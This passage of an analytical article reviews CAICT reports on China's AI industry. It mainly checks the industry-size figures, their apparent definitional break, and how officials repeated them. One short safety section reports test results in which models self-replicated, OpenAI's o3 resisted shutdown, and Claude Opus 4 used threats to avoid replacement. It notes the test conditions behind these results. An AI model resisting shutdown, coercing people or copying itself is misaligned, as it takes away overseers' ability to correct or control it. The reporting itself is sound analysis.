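The forecast runs to about the end of 2028, with a confidence interval of 30-fold to 149-fold growth. How plausible this is depends heavily on the starting point, which CAICT did not state in its text. A cluster of 0.1 gigawatts would grow to 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 10 gigawatts of data centres that OpenAI plans to build with Nvidia's support. But a cluster that started at one gigawatt would grow to 74 gigawatts, which is hard to believe given that CAICT itself calls electricity the main bottleneck.

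It is also too early to judge CAICT's *Industrial Intelligence Innovation and Development Report* (工业智能创新发展报告, March 2026), in which CAICT expected factories to combine models, agents and digital twins (detailed simulations of equipment) within three to five years.

### Safety: from misuse to loss of control

In the 2024 report, CAICT divided AI's dangers into faults in the systems and harm from misuse, attack or poor control. Most of its examples were familiar, such as fraud with faked faces and voices, military targeting and the energy that training consumes. The report covered extreme risks in a single sentence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

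In the 2025 report, CAICT divided risks into present and frontier ones, and its three frontier risks all concern models that might escape human control:

- **Self-replication:** researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves.
- **Resistance to shutdown:** in tests by Palisade Research, an American group, OpenAI's o3 refused to be shut down in 7 of 100 runs.
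- **Deception and coercion:** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown in a test, used threats to prevent it in 84% of runs.

CAICT left out the conditions of these experiments, which are important. For instance, Anthropic designed its scenario so that the model had almost no other way to avoid being replaced. The results show what models can do in tests, but don't measure how often they do it in ordinary use. Even so, the passage is a clear change from 2018, when CAICT thought the danger came from weak systems. CAICT and its alliance included frontier risks again in the keywords paper of October 2026.

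The practical measures are less developed. CAICT published AI safety commitments through its industry alliance in December 2024, and 22 companies had signed by the time of the 2025 report. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed their work on risk management, transparency, frontier safety research, and the security of models, data and infrastructure. CAICT presented this as self-regulation and mentioned no outside audit or penalty. The report does not name the signatories, so readers cannot tell from it which leading developers have not signed.

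CAICT's safety benchmark had grown from more than 500,000 test items in 2024 to more than a million. Its core subjects are prohibited content, social ethics and data security, and none of the three frontier risks is among them. CAICT pointed to Anthropic's policy as an example of testing whether a model has become dangerously capable.

### Sources and slips

CAICT does its best work when it measures something simple and explains how. For the 2025 report, it monitored DeepSeek-R1 on 11 named cloud platforms. Between February and September 2025, the average share of successful requests rose from 87.01% to 99.36%, and the wait for the first token fell from 3.07 seconds to 1.02 seconds. Anyone with accounts on those platforms could have made similar measurements. The Fangsheng results are harder to check because CAICT published its conclusions without the questions.

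For global comparisons, CAICT relies heavily on foreign data, mostly American, which makes the surveys less insular than their origin might suggest. Besides IDC, Gartner and Epoch AI, it used Stanford University's *AI Index* for figures on investment in generative AI. But some of the most serious claims rest on news reports. For the Fudan result, CAICT cited the portal Sina Finance instead of the study. Many of the industrial successes come from unnamed companies. CAICT reported, without a reference, that one steel mill had raised the accuracy of its width predictions to 83%.

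The reports also contain plain mistakes. In the 2025 report, CAICT gave the same identification number for two different papers, one on routing questions between models and the other on reinforcement learning for agents. In the 2024 report, it cited a Gartner forecast that 60% of the data used in AI development would be synthetic "by 2024". Gartner made the forecast in 2021, and by December 2024 CAICT should have been able to say whether it had come true.

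In that report, CAICT also wrote that "knowledge density", roughly a model's ability per parameter, doubled every eight months. It said a Chinese model with 2.4 billion parameters had matched GPT-3, which has 175 billion, an improvement of about 86 times. Dividing the parameter counts gives 73 times, and doubling every eight months over the 44 months between the two models would give only 45 times.

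## The industry-size figures and who used them

CAICT opens the main text of the 2025 report with the size of China's core AI industry. It calculated that the industry passed 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24% in a year, and would pass 1.2 trillion in 2025. It also counted more than 6,000 AI companies at the end of 2025. Ministers and state media have repeated these totals, often without naming CAICT. CAICT does not explain in the report how it arrived at them, so the best available check is to compare them with each other and with figures from other publishers.

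### How the figures fit together

CAICT released the 2024 total in September 2025. As Sun Wenbin (孙文彬, 2025) reported in *2024年全球人工智能IT总投资规模超3000亿美元*, its deputy chief engineer, Wang Aihua, presented the result, and CAICT called such monitoring important groundwork for developing the industry. The news site TechNode, in TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025), gave the revenue of each layer:

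- **Infrastructure:** 309.9 billion yuan, up 54%
- **Models and frameworks:** 31.5 billion yuan, up 18%
- **Applications:** 566.5 billion yuan, up 13%

These add up to 907.9 billion yuan. Dividing each layer by its growth gives the 2023 total that CAICT must have started from:

309.9 ÷ 1.54 + 31.5 ÷ 1.18 + 566.5 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 729 billion yuan

CAICT published its measurement for 2025 on 3 August 2026. It again put the industry above 1.2 trillion yuan, now with growth of 40%, according to ITHome (IT之家, 2026), in *中国信通院：2025 年我国人工智能产业规模超 1.2 万亿元，同比增长 40%*. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) adds that infrastructure grew by 59%, models and frameworks by 189%, and applications by 22%. Applied to the 2024 figures, these rates give a more exact total:

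309.9 × 1.59 + 31.5 × 2.89 + 566.5 × 1.22 ≈ 1,275 billion yuan

That is 40% more than in 2024, as CAICT reported, and the shares of the three layers also match to within about a percentage point. The forecast of "more than 1.2 trillion" was correct, though CAICT made it in December, when the year was nearly over.

CAICT put the industry at 508 billion yuan in 2022, up 18%, according to China Banking News. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan Xingzhou, 2024) gives a 2023 total of 578.4 billion yuan, up 13.9%, from a report released at an exhibition in Tianjin, but does not name the report's publisher. Dividing 578.4 by 1.139 gives 508, which matches CAICT's 2022 figure, so the 2023 figure probably belongs to the same series.

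| Year | Billion yuan | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 508 | 18% | China Banking News |
| 2023 | 578.4 | 13.9% | Yan; CAICT not named |
| 2024 | over 900 | 24% | TechNode |
| 2025 (forecast) | over 1,200 | not stated | 2025 report |
| 2025 (measured) | over 1,200 | 40% | Xinhua |

### The break in the series

The published total for 2023 was 578.4 billion yuan, but CAICT's growth rates for 2024 imply a 2023 total of about 729 billion, 26% more. Measured from the published total, growth in 2024 would be 57%, not 24%. If the Tianjin figure was CAICT's, the institute must have widened its definition or found more revenue before September 2025. Neither the 2025 report nor TechNode's coverage mentions a revision.

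In November 2024, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use, put the core industry at nearly 600 billion yuan in its *Generative AI Application Development Report* (生成式人工智能应用发展报告). CNNIC did not measure this figure itself, and its footnote credits an item on the news site Huanqiu. The figure is close to the 578.4 billion published for 2023, so comparing it with CAICT's 900 billion for 2024 mixes two years as well as two definitions.

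A later CNNIC figure is a better comparison. In July 2025 CNNIC put the industry above 700 billion yuan, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). A month earlier, Beijing's city government had valued the capital's core AI industries at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called this half of the country's total, which implies about the same national figure (*Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"*, 2025).

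The July figure of 700 billion is 21% higher than 578.4 billion, so it looks like a continuation of the old series. Two months later, CAICT published a total for the same year that was about 30% higher. The gap for 2023 is similar, which would make sense if CAICT had widened its definition once and applied it to both years.

### What counts as AI revenue

Much of the uncertainty concerns products that only partly depend on AI. Applications made up 62% of CAICT's total for 2024, and TechNode attributes their growth to AI phones, computers and connected cars. A statistician could count an AI phone's full price, only the part that buyers pay for the AI features, or nothing. TechNode does not report which method CAICT used.

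The choice can change the total by hundreds of billions of yuan. According to 每经网's *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (2026), an MIIT official said more than 100 million AI phones, AI computers and similar devices shipped in the first half of 2026. At an assumed 2,000 yuan each, they would bring in more than 200 billion yuan in six months. Including more such devices could explain the break in CAICT's series, though this is a guess.

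A second difference is between revenue and added value, which is what a company earns from sales minus what it pays for materials and services. Suppose a chip maker that buys nothing from other companies sells a chip for 100 yuan. A server maker builds the chip into a machine it sells for 150 yuan, and a cloud company earns 200 yuan from renting the machine out. Their combined revenue is 450 yuan, but their added value is only 200 yuan, because revenue counts the chip three times.

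China Banking News and Xinhua Silk Road's *Burgeoning AI industry adds new impetus to Chinese economy* (2023) describe the 508 billion yuan for 2022 as added value. *我国已发布超10亿参数规模大模型79个* (2023), on the state broadcaster's website 央视网, calls the same number the industry's "scale" (规模). TechNode's figures for 2024 are revenue. If the 2022 number really was added value, it does not belong in the same series. But switching to revenue would normally raise the total by far more than 26%, so loose wording in the press seems more likely.

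Local governments also count differently. Zhejiang province reported that its AI companies had an operating income of 388.7 billion yuan in 2021, according to China Daily's *2022 Zhejiang Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Report released* (2022). That would be 90% of the national total for 2021, which CAICT's figures for 2022 imply was about 431 billion yuan. Zhejiang counted the companies' total income, presumably including what they earned outside AI.

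Shanghai's total is also hard to reconcile with the others. In *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026), the city government estimated its AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan, or 43% of the national total calculated above. If Beijing still had half, only 7% would remain for the rest of the country, including Guangdong and Zhejiang, which CAICT lists among the five leading regions. The local figures therefore can't be added up to check the national one.

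Market researchers can count much more narrowly. *China AI industry to see scale reach over $240b* (Fan Feifei, 2024) reports that CCID Consulting expected the Chinese AI market to reach 1.73 trillion yuan only in 2035. By CAICT's count, the industry had already reached almost three-quarters of that size in 2025. Yan's article, by contrast, gives a market size of 14.4 trillion yuan in connection with generative AI, about 25 times the figure it gives for the core industry.

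CAICT was working on a common definition while it published these totals. Its 2025 report lists two draft industry standards, one setting the boundary of the AI industry and the other the criteria for an AI company. According to Xinhua, CAICT had led the drafting of both by August 2026, to give statistics, policy and business a common basis. Until such standards are widely used, two bodies can publish very different totals without either being wrong.

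### The targets of 2017

The State Council's *New Generation AI Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划, 2017) called for a core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. By CAICT's figures, China's core AI industry passed 400 billion yuan by 2022 at the latest and 1 trillion in 2025.

The first of these results is fairly secure, because 508 billion yuan is well above the target and CAICT published it before the apparent change in definition. The second depends on that change. If the older total of 700 billion for 2024 had grown by the same 40%, the industry would have reached 980 billion in 2025, just under the target, though China would still be far ahead of schedule.

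The plan also set goals for 2025 that revenue does not measure, such as major breakthroughs in basic theory and world-leading results in some technologies. China could meet the revenue target largely by selling more phones, without achieving these other goals.

### From forecast to official result

The Chinese press reported the forecast cautiously when it appeared in December 2025. The *People's Daily* front-page article *今年人工智能核心产业规模有望超万亿元* (2025), published on 15 December, named CAICT and called the figure a preliminary estimate. Xinhua's *Research institute* (2025) also named CAICT and used the word "expected". In *2025年人工智能核心产业规模有望破万亿元* (2025), the state broadcaster CCTV quoted Wei Kai, the head of CAICT's AI institute, as predicting that the total would exceed 1.2 trillion yuan.

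CAICT's name then disappeared from the official statements:

- **26 December 2025:** a national conference on industry and information technology put the industry above 1 trillion yuan for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025). The year still had five days to run.
- **21 January 2026:** MIIT expected the total to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) credited the ministry and quoted Vice Minister Zhang Yunming on chips and computing power from the same press conference.
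- **5 March 2026:** Li Lecheng, the minister, gave 1.2 trillion as the result for 2025 during the annual session of the legislature, as Xinhua reported in *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) repeated it in the same form.

Li spoke five months before CAICT published its measurement. The ministry may have had newer data from CAICT by then, and the number turned out to be right. But readers in March could not tell whether it was a measurement or December's forecast restated in the past tense.

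Officials had cited an undated total before. In July 2023 Vice Minister Xu Xiaolan put the core industry at 500 billion yuan, according to Wang Ke (王可, 2023) in *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*. Six months later, 央视网's *我国人工智能企业数量超4400家 算力总规模全球第二* (2024) gave the same 500 billion yuan as the current total, citing MIIT, although the number of companies had risen from 4,300 to 4,400.

The latest example is from 2 December 2026, when 每经网 reported from a conference in Beijing that the industry "currently" exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan and had more than 6,600 companies. The first figure matches CAICT's total for 2025, and the second matches its count for June 2026. The article presented both as progress since the start of a campaign to bring AI into manufacturing. Newer revenue data was already available by then. 央视新闻's *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026) reported that an MIIT official said on 24 November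 that the figure for the first half of 2026 was expected to be more than 750 billion yuan.

Press coverage has also simplified the explanation for the growth. In December 2025, the *People's Daily* and CCTV reported that wider use of large models in production was driving the industry's expansion. In CAICT's later figures, however, infrastructure accounted for about half of the increase in 2025, or 183 billion of 367 billion yuan. The two outlets also gave production's previous share of large-model applications as 19.9%, while CAICT's report a month later gave it as 18.8%.

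### A research paper logged as a rule

Foreign specialists have mostly used CAICT's papers differently, to learn how Chinese experts see the field. CSET describes its translations as research reports by Chinese think tanks, most of them government-affiliated, and recommends them as a source of "Chinese expert views". DigiChina read the 2018 security paper similarly.

Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks government measures on digital technology, lists CAICT's July 2021 paper as "adopted" at national level by the executive branch of the central government. The entry, *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, classifies the policy instrument as a "design requirement" for companies that develop AI.

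This gives the paper an authority it didn't have. It only made recommendations, which developers could ignore without penalty. The entry describes CAICT as a think tank and labels the event an "outline", so a careful reader can spot the problem. But anyone who used only the database's categories to count China's AI rules would count this paper alongside the binding rules on recommendation algorithms.

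The paper still belongs in a record of Chinese policy debates, but "published research" would have been an accurate label.

### Can CAICT measure its own ministry's industry?

CAICT's independence is easy to question because it is an institute under MIIT, which promotes the AI industry and whose minister cites the industry's growth as an achievement. CAICT calculates that growth and tests the industry's products. It also led the drafting of the standards that define the industry, and a wider definition produces a larger total.

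CAICT's defenders can answer that the same position gives it information that outsiders would struggle to get. The 2025 report, for example, drew on CAICT's assessments of data sets at several large state-owned companies. Those assessments found repeated content, missing details and data unrelated to the business. Companies rarely show such weaknesses to a market research firm. Someone also has to define a new industry before anyone can measure it, and the people who test its products are reasonable candidates to do so.

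CAICT shows little sign of simply producing flattering numbers. It reported that Chinese models were behind in reasoning, and the 13.9% growth figure for 2023, if it is CAICT's, was modest for a year when large models attracted so much attention. The layers and totals for 2024 and 2025 also agree with each other, which suggests a consistent calculation. The apparent widening of the definition may simply reflect how much more common AI phones and computers had become.

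But CAICT's access to companies helps outsiders only if it explains how it used that access, and it has explained very little about the industry total. Readers need to know which companies it counts, how much of a phone's or car's price it includes, and whether it removes sales between companies in the industry. They also need the earlier years recalculated under the current definition. CAICT must already have done this for 2023 to calculate growth of 24% for 2024.
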